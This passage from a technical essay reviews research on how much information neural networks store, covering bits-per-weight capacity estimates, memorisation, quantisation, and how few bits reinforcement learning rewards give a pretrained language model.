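where L̂(h) is the training loss of function h. This has the same form as the policy compression rule, π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp[βQ(s,a)]. The prior over functions corresponds to the agent's habits, low loss corresponds to high reward, and N/(λL_max) corresponds to β. More data therefore has the same effect as a larger β. With few examples, the learner stays close to its prior, just as an agent with little information stays close to its habits.

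The unification connects inductive bias to the information a learner uses to select its function. The limit on bits per decision remains a separate explanation because it applies to a different quantity. With a suitable prior, selecting the first-digit rule can take much less information than selecting the arbitrary table, even though both have the same policy complexity.

### Information in the weights

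Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, applied the idea directly to neural networks by putting a price on the information that the weights contain about the training data. Their training objective is

prediction loss + β I(w;D)

Here w stands for the weights, D for the training set, and I(w;D) for the mutual information between them. The prediction loss is the total over all training examples, and β is the penalty per unit of information.

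This objective is closely related to the PAC-Bayes bound. If the prior is the average of the learned weight distributions over all possible datasets, the average KL divergence equals I(w;D), and no other prior gives a lower average. Training then resembles a channel whose input is the dataset and whose output is the weights. In policy compression, P(a) is likewise an average, taken over the agent's policy in each state.

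The theory makes a precise prediction for random labels. With ten classes, memorising a label reduces the loss by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and adds at least 2.3 nats of information to the weights. Memorising is therefore worthwhile only if β is below 1, however many examples there are. Achille and Soatto could not calculate I(w;D) for real networks, so they added random noise to the weights and calculated an upper limit from the amount of noise. Networks trained on random CIFAR10 labels switched sharply from memorising to not memorising near β = 1, and three quite different designs behaved similarly. By Achille and Soatto's measure, memorising took about 3 nats per random label.

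With true labels, the networks could learn the data without memorising them over a wide range of β above 1. A general rule needs a fixed amount of information and improves the predictions for every example, so it can be worth learning even when the penalty on information is too high to make memorising single labels worthwhile.

These experiments explicitly penalise information in the weights, whereas ordinary training has no such penalty. Achille and Soatto argue that gradient descent with small batches implicitly applies a similar penalty, because it favours flat regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Weights in these regions need less precision, so they take fewer bits to record.

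The amount of information also depends on how one measures it. The upper limit that Achille and Soatto use contains an arbitrary constant. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) compare choosing a code to choosing a unit of measurement. They note that the code length of millions of weights usually far exceeds that of the training labels, so the total is not very informative, and they instead study how the information in the weights changes as the penalty on it changes.

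### The chance of drawing a trained network

If random initial weights serve as the prior, the information needed to specify a trained network depends on the probability of drawing it by chance. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated this probability for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They counted a draw as a match if its predictions differed from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average. The estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

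Their method starts at the trained weights and moves away in a random direction until the predictions have changed by more than the permitted amount. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the surrounding region's volume. Most of the volume comes from a few directions in which the region extends unusually far, and random sampling nearly always misses them. To reduce this problem, the researchers used records kept by the Adam training method to sample the flatter directions more often.

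The probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per weight. Storing each weight as a 16-bit number would take only about 500 million bits, so either the initial distribution is a very inefficient code for this network or the 1.2 billion figure is far too high. The method tends to underestimate the volume, which inflates the number of bits. It also measures only one region of weight settings, and settings outside that region may give the same predictions. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

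Comparisons between networks are more useful than the total. Pythia's estimated volume shrank during training, so its description became longer. The researchers also trained two image networks with 3.4 million weights each on CIFAR10, one of them with an extra objective that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. After training, this "poisoned" network generalised worse and occupied a smaller volume than the other, as predicted. Earlier in training, however, it had occupied the larger volume, because the extra objective slowed its learning. A short description can therefore mean either that a network has found a simple rule or that it has learned little.

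### How more data changes what is worth learning

Marty and colleagues tested whether description lengths can predict which features a network uses. They trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each image also had a colour and, in some experiments, a watermark made of black and white pixels along one edge.

In one experiment, the shape of the digit always gave the right label, and the colour did so 75% of the time. In another, the shape gave the right label only 85% of the time, and the colour alone was uninformative. A watermark showed which of two colour schemes applied, so the colour and watermark together always gave the right label. To use them together, a network had to learn 100 arbitrary patterns.

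To measure the description length of each rule, the researchers used prequential coding:

- They shuffled the other features so that only one could help to predict the label.
- They trained new networks on larger and larger samples, and used each network to predict the next block of labels.
- They added up the loss on these blocks beyond what the final network would have incurred.

For example, if the excess were 0.5 bits per label for the first 1,000 labels and 0.1 bits per label for the next 5,000, the rule's description length would be 1,000 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

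Marty and colleagues used these lengths to calculate how much data would justify using each rule. They then trained networks on images with all the features and observed which ones affected the networks' answers. In the first experiment, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to shape as the amount of data increased. In the second, they switched from shape to the watermark. The switches occurred near the predicted dataset sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed sizes across all the variations. The networks needed less data to switch to shape when colour was less reliable, and more data to switch from shape to the watermark when there were more watermark patterns. They switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

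More data did not always make the networks more dependable. In the second experiment, it led them to switch from using the digit's shape to using watermarks that would be useless in a new setting. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes protect against this.

The networks probably did not delay using the watermarks for lack of storage. The 100 patterns and their colour schemes take at most 3,300 bits to record, and the networks had about 850,000 weights. Even a tenth of a bit per weight would provide 85,000 bits. The networks also stayed the same size throughout, so a change in capacity cannot explain why they switched.

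The experiments used simple images and networks with only two hidden layers, and the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. Real tasks often have many overlapping features that a network can combine.

### A cap and a price

A budget can be a cap on a function's length or a penalty for each bit. The two can lead to the same choice in one network but different choices when the network grows. The table shows three functions that a learner could choose for the same dataset.

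| Function | Bits to describe it | Bits to record the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough rule | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Accurate rule | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Accurate rule with a table of exceptions | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

Suppose one learner chooses the function that fits best under a cap of 2,000 bits. Another has no cap but chooses the function with the lowest total of description bits and label bits, counting each equally. Both choose the accurate rule. If the network becomes ten times as large and the cap rises to 20,000 bits, the first learner switches to the table of exceptions. The second keeps the accurate rule, as long as the description lengths stay the same. It would make the same choice if each bit of description counted as anywhere between 0.1 and about 2.8 label bits.

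Wilson argues on similar grounds for a preference for simplicity rather than a restriction to simple models. In Wilson's comparison, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty on its higher-order terms did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, across small and large datasets and targets of varying complexity. The 2nd-order polynomial's low order helped when it suited the target but prevented a good fit to more complicated targets.

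The complexity limit in Mingard and colleagues' experiments was a cap of this kind. Raising it harmed the learner with no preference for simplicity but hardly affected the network with a strong one. Pakman and colleagues explain why a preference can have this effect. If random weights compute the target function with probability p, a learner that guesses weights at random until it finds the target needs 1/p guesses on average. It is effectively choosing among about 1/p functions, no matter how many more the network could compute.

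Achille and Soatto varied both the number of weights and the penalty on information in image networks. As they added weights, with ordinary weight decay, test error levelled off instead of rising. Changing the penalty produced the classic pattern of high test error when the weights held too little or too much information. These results fit a penalty on information better than a fixed limit on storage, although test error only indirectly measures how complex the networks' behaviour was.

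Description lengths can also change with network size. Under McAllester's second code, doubling a network from one million to two million weights lengthens the description of a function with ten non-zero weights from about 380 to 390 bits. Under the first code, the description doubles in length, from 16 million to 32 million bits. A penalty on description length therefore gives a definite prediction about larger networks only if someone measures the lengths again or shows that they stay nearly constant.

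### Can a budget explain anything?

A critic can object that every bias is a budget in this sense. For any learner, one can record how often it chooses each function and assign shorter codes to the functions it chooses more often, whatever those functions are. Saying that the learner chose a function because it had a short code would then only repeat that the learner tends to choose it.

Kolmogorov complexity does not fully solve this problem. Changing the programming language alters the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can exceed the length of a short string. Mingard and colleagues also tested a function of five binary digits whose list of outputs repeats the pattern 1001 eight times. The list is simple as measured by a compression program, but their network never produced it in 100 million random settings. It therefore probably takes at least 25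 bits to specify in the network's own code, compared with 32 bits for an arbitrary list of 32 outputs.

PAC-Bayes bounds have a related limitation. Wilson notes that a bound remains valid even if the network never used the researcher's prior. A tight bound therefore shows that the learned function has a short description in the researcher's code, and it supports a guarantee about new inputs, but it does not show that the description's length influenced training.

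Defenders of the unified view can reply that a code explains something if researchers fix it in advance and measure its lengths separately from the choice they want to predict. Marty and colleagues did this by measuring each feature on its own and then predicting the dataset sizes at which networks would switch between features. These predictions could have been wrong, and researchers could not have derived them from the claim that networks prefer simple functions alone.

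The reply works for that experiment, but it gives "budget" a narrower meaning. The experiment measures the loss a network incurs while it learns a feature, which depends on the network's design and training method as well as on the feature. A critic could explain the same result without information limits, by saying that networks use features they can learn from few examples until they have enough data to make better ones worthwhile. The unified view adds a way to calculate how much data that takes. The preference is still not evidence of scarce storage, because these networks had room for the harder-to-learn features before they began to use them.

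## Whether storage capacity is scarce in frontier language models

Most of the networks discussed so far, including those in Marty and colleagues' experiments, had far more storage capacity than their tasks required. Frontier language models, the most capable ones at a given time, may be different. The largest have trillions of weights, but developers also train them on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments). Whether such a model is overparameterised depends on how many bits it can store compared with how many its training text contains.

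### Measuring capacity with random strings

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training networks on random strings, from which a network cannot generalise. They drew each string's 64 tokens at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token takes 11 bits to record and a string takes 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits each string would take to record using the network's predictions. If a string took only 204 bits, for example, the network had stored 500 bits about it.

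Networks with about 100,000 to 20 million weights completely memorised small sets of strings, but when they were trained on larger and larger sets, the total number of stored bits stopped rising. Across 16 network designs, this maximum averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9% to the capacity. The commonly quoted figure of 3.6 bits per weight is an estimate for 16-bit networks.

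Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with short passages of web text, after removing duplicates. To separate memorisation from general knowledge of the language, they compared each network with a stronger one trained on much more text, and counted as memorisation only the amount by which the first network predicted a passage better than the stronger one. Memorisation rose as the training set grew, then fell once the set exceeded the network's capacity.

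They also gave the networks the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the networks continued it exactly. Networks trained on very small sets continued every training passage exactly. Networks trained on large sets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so they succeeded because the text was predictable, not because they remembered it.

### Double descent

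The same experiments showed double descent, a pattern in which error on new data falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Error rose as the training set approached the network's capacity and dropped quickly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store every passage separately has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns.

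This is the best evidence that limited storage can make a network generalise. A network's capacity, estimated from random strings, indicated how much real text it needed before it began to generalise. Larger networks needed more text. A preference for simple functions would not by itself predict that generalisation begins when the amount of text reaches the network's capacity.

However, a larger training set also provides more evidence for general patterns. Marty and colleagues' networks switched to more complex rules as their data increased, although they had plenty of spare capacity throughout. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that double descent also occurs when the data are fixed and the network grows. Error then falls a second time in networks much larger than the data require, so a shortage of storage cannot be the cause. The small transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*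 learned modular division without delay even when they had capacity to spare, so learning a general rule does not always require a shortage.

Morris and colleagues tested their account on larger networks by trying to tell from a network's loss on a passage whether it had trained on that passage. They fitted a formula based on the ratio of capacity to dataset size, then used it to predict how well this test would work for networks with 124 million and 1.56 billion weights. They chose dataset sizes for which the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The results were within 0.03 of the predictions of 0.55 and 0.95, but fell 0.04 and 0.09 below the prediction of 0.75 for the two networks. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, the formula predicts that the test does no better than guessing on an average passage.

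### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how well networks store facts rather than exact strings. They invented up to 20 million people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. These details carry about 47 bits per person. The sentences varied from one biography to the next, so the networks had to learn the facts rather than a fixed wording. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the networks stored about 2 bits per weight, so a network with 100 million weights could learn the details of roughly 4 million people. After 100 exposures, they stored only about 1 bit per weight.

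Training length also affects capacity measurements made with random strings. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained all the weights of a small language model on such strings. The model stored 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The amount stored was still growing slowly at the end, so such estimates are lower limits.

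| Study | What the networks stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.785 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings, 16-bit numbers | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings, 32-bit numbers | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | random strings, 256,000 steps | 3.95 |

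Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier estimates of storage capacity are too low because the networks were trained too briefly and tuned too little. They looked for the narrowest transformer that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, tuning the training settings for each case and showing the network each fact up to 40,000 times. The width needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, so each fixed increase in width multiplied the number of facts the network could hold. Earlier studies had found that storage grew in proportion to the number of weights.

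The result comes from single-layer networks and at most 49,920 facts. It also leaves out the embedding table, which holds learned numbers for each person, place or relation and grew with the dataset. The number of bits stored per weight must also have a ceiling, since a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits. Still, the study is a good reason to treat 3.6 bits per weight as an estimate for one training procedure rather than a fixed limit.

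### Storage per token of training text

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage for each token.

The text contains much more information than that. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 after accounting for how common each token is. After the early part of training, a model can predict most of its text fairly well, so each new token provides only about 3 bits of new information.

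Ord checked this figure against GPT-4, using rough estimates of a trillion weights and 10 trillion training tokens. At about 30 bits per weight, the model has a capacity of 30 trillion bits, or 3 bits per token, which equals the information each token provides. The close match surprised Ord, who guessed that inefficient learning roughly cancels out inefficient storage.

GPT-4's storage capacity matches the information in its training text only if we count nearly every bit of each 32-bit weight as usable storage. At 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-4 would have 0.36 bits of storage per token, enough for about an eighth of that information.

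The next table shows the same calculation for several open-weight models. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* collects the model sizes and token counts that developers report, including those for the five named open-weight models from OLMo 3 to Kimi K2.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Storage at 3.6 bits per weight | Storage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smaller version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 GB | 0.002 bits |
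| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 14 GB | 0.02 bits |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 106 GB | 0.02 bits |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 23 trillion | 160 GB | 0.06 bits |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 180 GB | 0.08 bits |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 450 GB | 0.23 bits |
| GPT-4 (Ord's estimate) | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 450 GB | 0.36 bits |

If each token carries about 3 bits, the training text contains between 8 and 1,600 times as much information as these models can store. Even if a network could use all 16 bits of every weight, GPT-4 could store only 1.6 bits per token, and the others less. None of these models is overparameterised relative to its training text, so the random-label networks of 2016 are a poor guide to this stage of training.

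Some newer models are larger. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open model at its release in July 2026. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3 bits for each of about 3.4 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of the number of tokens used to train Kimi K2. Many other current models are smaller. Artificial Analysis's *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* lists 774 billion weights for Tencent's Hy4 and 753 billion for GLM-5.3.

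Limited exposure, as well as limited capacity, may explain why a language model forgets most of its training text. Morris and colleagues showed their networks each random string many times. Their network with 6.86 million weights could hold about 36,000 strings, and it would have seen each one about 57,000 times over a full course of training. In large-scale pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model often goes through its data only about once. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000, so a network may retain little of a passage it sees once, even if it has plenty of space.

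### Information that grows more slowly than capacity

How much a model has learned differs from how much text it has read. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) estimated an upper limit on how much information training adds to the weights. They added up the loss during training beyond what the final model would have incurred, as Marty and colleagues did to measure the length of a rule. If the loss hardly falls during training, the model cannot have learned much.

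They applied it to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, at the point where each model had seen about 20 tokens per weight. This is roughly the ratio that gives the best predictions for a given amount of computation. The upper limit grew approximately as

600,000 × √N bits

where N is the number of weights. That is about 19 bits per weight for a model with a billion weights and 6 for one with 10 billion. If the trend continues, it falls to 1.9 bits at 100 billion weights and 0.6 at a trillion. It drops below 4 bits per weight somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights, beyond the largest model they tested.

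These results suggest that capacity grows faster than the information available to fill it, at least when developers increase data in proportion to model size. Finzi and colleagues also use them to argue that the gap between a model's error on training text and its error on new text should shrink as models grow. They acknowledge that this does not explain why the models contain so little information, because they take the shape of the loss curve as given.

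Not all current models are trained on 20 tokens per weight, and in Finzi and colleagues' derivation the information in a model depends on the number of tokens, not the number of weights. A rough extrapolation gives an upper limit of about 0.5 bits per weight for Kimi K2, which would leave most of its capacity unused. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the limit would be about 65 bits per weight, far more than the weights can hold, so it does not show whether that model is full. The exact figures are uncertain because the extrapolation extends to about 60 times as many tokens as the original measurements used, but a very large model trained for a relatively short time is clearly more likely to have unused capacity.

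In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) divide the information in a dataset into structure, which a learner with limited computing power can discover and use, and the remainder, which looks random to that learner. They estimated both for text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million weights. Structure was a tiny fraction of the information in each case, although text had the most structure. In the images, over 99% of the information was random detail such as exact pixel values.

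A model too small to store all the information in its corpus may still have room for all the structure it can find. Most of the 3 bits in each token are details of wording that the model could not have predicted and that will rarely be useful again.

### Rare facts as a measure of size

Some unpredictable details are useful, however. A model cannot work out from general principles the year a particular bridge opened, so it has to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses such facts to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, from well-known facts to the research topics of little-cited computer scientists.

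Li first tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Many were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The total number of weights in these models predicted their scores better than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar. Their model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its weights per token, but an ordinary model of the same total size stored only about 1.3 times as much.

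This relationship gives estimates of about 4.7 trillion weights for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and only two of the open models could be used to check estimates above a trillion. Models that often decline to answer also score lower than their knowledge would justify. Li attributes the low estimate for Claude Opus 4.8, 236 billion weights, to refusals.

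Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. According to a trend known as the densing law, the number of weights needed for a given level of general ability halves every three and a half months. If the same were true of rare facts, scores on them at a fixed model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points per month. They rose by about 0.1 points per month, which is not clearly different from zero. Better training methods have therefore reduced the space needed for skills much more than the space needed for facts.

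Larger models may store more rare facts either because smaller models are full or because larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact. The first explanation is the natural one, but Li also cites evidence that larger models learn facts more effectively during training, which supports the second.

Two reports from the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggest different answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares a smaller model, V4-Flash, with a larger one, V4-Pro. V4-Flash was much weaker on factual questions, which the report attributes to its having fewer weights, but it still beat the previous best open model on code and mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with 552 billion weights in its main network that had about as much world knowledge as V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. The report partly credits better selection of the training data. The similar results suggest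 that V4-Pro was probably not using its capacity efficiently, although the comparison leaves out any weights outside the main network.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, useless training data reduced how much useful knowledge networks stored. They mixed useful biographies with seven times as many tokens of useless ones. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the networks stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored less than networks trained for 100 exposures without the useless text, by a factor of 1.3. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage cut the shortfall at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token did not change the size of the network, which means that much of the shortfall came from how the network's capacity was used during training.

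### Rounding the weights

Another way to look for spare capacity is quantisation, which rounds a trained model's weights to fewer bits. If the weights are full of information, rounding should damage the model. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity of Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. A 4-bit weight can in principle hold 2 bits of information, so the networks evidently spread their information inefficiently across the digits of each weight.

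Some large models already use 4-bit weights. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a model with 284 billion weights that stores its experts in 4 bits and most of the rest in 8. A 4-bit weight can hold at most 4 bits, still more than 3.6, so a model that works well at this precision could be using nearly all of its capacity or only a little. Lower precision is more informative. Morris and colleagues note that some language models remain largely useful at fewer than 2 bits per weight, so the abilities they keep must fit in that space, though they may have lost rare facts.

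If more training data gradually filled the weights, rounding the weights should harm heavily trained models more. Kumar and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues reported this pattern in 2024. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) tested the claim on hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected the harm from rounding more than the amount of data did.

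The clearest case was SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The damage from rounding rose early in training, then stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply only when the developers reduced the learning rate at the end. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own models with 160 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens. Rounding did about the same damage to all of these models after the learning rate had fallen. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the earlier studies confused the effect of more data with that of the learning rate.

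*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 76 rounded versions of models from five families. At the same number of bits, the damage ranged from slight to severe depending on model size, rounding method and task. In the 2025 study by Finzi and colleagues, rounding to 4 bits did less damage to larger models, which fits the study's finding that larger models contain less information per weight. But because the damage also depends on the rounding method and the task, it is a poor measure of how much of its capacity a model uses.

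### Would a shortage of storage simplify behaviour?

A model can have too little storage for its whole training corpus and still have plenty for any one behaviour. When the sixteen-state example was extended to twenty digits, an arbitrary table of actions took more than a million bits to write down. At 3.6 bits per weight, that table would fill about 290,000 weights, or less than 0.004% of a model with 8 billion. The model has room for the table, so if it learns a short rule instead, the table's size alone cannot explain why.

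Defenders of the limited-information explanation can reply that a behaviour shares the model's storage with everything else the model learns. If storage is full, even a small lookup table takes up space that something else could use. Suppose a fact takes 9 bits to store and comes up ten times in training. Storing it reduces the total loss by at most 90 bits, or 10 bits for each bit of storage. The table below compares this with a policy that takes a million bits to store.

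| What the model could store | Storage | Reduction in loss | Reduction per bit stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | 9 bits | 90 bits | 10 |
| The main part of the policy | 900,000 bits | 99.5 million bits | about 111 |
| Rare exceptions to the policy | 100,000 bits | 500,000 bits | 5 |

If the model has many such facts to learn and no spare capacity, it does best to keep the main part of the policy and drop the exceptions, even though the whole policy uses a tiny share of its storage. With spare capacity, it would keep everything. Pressure to store facts could therefore simplify a policy, but it would mostly remove details the model seldom needs, and behaviour that matters in much of the training text would be among the last to be removed.

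This argument assumes that training puts each bit where it reduces the loss most. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with useless biographies supports only part of that assumption. The useless text crowded out useful facts, so different kinds of content compete for storage. But the large improvement from a simple marker suggests that gradient descent had been dividing that storage badly. A network might also waste storage in one part while running short in another.

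The evidence suggests that capacity limits skills less than it limits facts. If developers can now fit the same general ability into far fewer weights, the older, larger models had enough room for it, and the improvement came from better data or training. Defenders of the inductive-bias explanation can add that a preference for short rules would produce the same simple behaviour whether or not the model was full, and that training puts little pressure on a model to memorise details it sees only once, however much space it has.

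A shortage of storage would not reduce policy complexity either, which is 1 bit for both the twenty-digit table and the much shorter parity rule. So there is no particular reason to expect the habit-like behaviour that Gershman and Lai's theory predicts, even in a model whose storage is full of facts.

Storage is even less likely to be the limit for behaviour that developers teach a model after pretraining. Suppose they use 10,000 example answers of 500 tokens each. At 3 bits per token, the answers contain about 15 million bits, or 0.05% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights. Developers often freeze the original weights and train a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of added weights. Tan and colleagues found that such adapters can store between 2 and 3.4 bits per weight, so one with 4 to 8 million weights could memorise all 10,000 answers. A model can therefore have far more weights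 than it needs to memorise the examples that teach a behaviour, even if it is far too small to memorise its pretraining text.

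## How much information reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning may use even less of a language model's storage than training on example answers does, because the model learns only from scores for its own attempts. The reward may therefore contain too few bits to specify a complicated change, which would be a third explanation for simple behaviour.

### One bit per attempt

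In the simplest setup, the model writes a complete answer to a problem and a program marks it right or wrong. Each attempt is one episode. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, then make the tokens of successful attempts more likely. Most versions also make the tokens of failed attempts less likely. In GRPO, the dominant method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. The difference, called the advantage, sets how strongly the attempt changes the weights.

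If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The average information per attempt reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time. A rare success provides more than one bit, but the model has to go through many nearly uninformative failures to get it. If the model almost always succeeds, it likewise goes through many nearly uninformative successes before an informative failure.

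Researchers at Thinking Machines give a short proof that this limit holds no matter how many weights an update changes. The model writes each attempt itself, so the text contains no new information about which answers earn the reward. The advantage is the only part of the update that depends on the reward, so the update cannot contain more information about the task than the advantage does. A model that never succeeds always has an advantage of zero and learns nothing. GRPO also learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group gets the same result. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 32 attempts has about a 72% chance of containing no successes.

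In the study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that reasoning problems take more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so reinforcement learning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 in pretraining. For long agent tasks, it can provide less than a millionth of a bit per token. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning on 10 trillion tokens would supply at most a billion bits. A model with a trillion weights, each storing 3.6 bits, could hold that in less than 0.03% of its capacity.

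### How small an adapter can be

If the reward supplies so little information, a small adapter should be able to hold everything the model learns from it. Thinking Machines tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset and 32 attempts at each. The rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter adds a rank-one matrix to each weight matrix and has about 3 million weights for this model. It matched the accuracy of full training once the researchers tuned the learning rate for each method. Tan and colleagues measured a capacity of 2 to 2.5 bits per weight for rank-one adapters on pretrained models, so this adapter could store about 20 times as much information as the rewards supplied.

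The result also held for a Qwen model trained on a larger and harder set of mathematics problems. The model improved at almost the same rate with adapters of different sizes as with full training, and in both cases it learned to backtrack and check its own work. *Tina* describes a model with 1.5 billion weights that was trained with reinforcement learning using only adapters and is competitive with the leading reasoning models built on the same base.

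An adapter's placement matters as well as its storage capacity. In the MATH experiments, adapters attached only to the attention layers did worse than adapters on the other layers, although even a rank-one attention adapter would have more weights than there were bits of information in the rewards.

### Thirteen weights

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used far smaller adapters. (Morris also led the study that estimated a storage capacity of 3.6 bits per weight.) Their method forms several fixed, random combinations of the strongest patterns in each weight matrix. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers that set how much of each combination to add. All the layers can share the same list.

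They applied it to a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems. The table shows the model's accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Trained weights | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

At 16 bits each, 13 weights take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Even a single trained weight raised accuracy by about 4 points.

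Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs larger adapters because it weights every token of a worked solution equally, so the model has to store incidental wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many different attempts at the same problem. Features that help it succeed occur more often in the rewarded attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

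Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained weights to reach 95% of the performance of full training. Training only 196 weights on harder problems raised the same 7.6-billion-weight model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for full training.

### A short change to a long policy

The 208 bits describe only the change to the pretrained model, so they are useless without it. They could not by themselves specify a policy that reads English and solves word problems. The pretrained model can store about 27 billion bits, at 3.6 bits per weight.

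A short update can also make behaviour more complicated, so the length of an update does not measure the complexity of the policy it produces. Suppose a model already contains the first-digit rule and an arbitrary table for all the twenty-digit states, with a one-bit switch that determines which it follows. Flipping the switch from the rule to the table replaces a short rule with a policy that takes more than a million bits to write down.

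Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. A 26-character instruction, "Work through this in steps", can have a similar effect, but only on a reader who can already do the work.

The 13-weight result may not generalise. All the experiments were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained weights to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained weights. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In another comparison in the same study, the untrained Qwen model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained weights scored 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15. The lower baseline in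 the first comparison may partly result from the test's prompt or its method of extracting answers.

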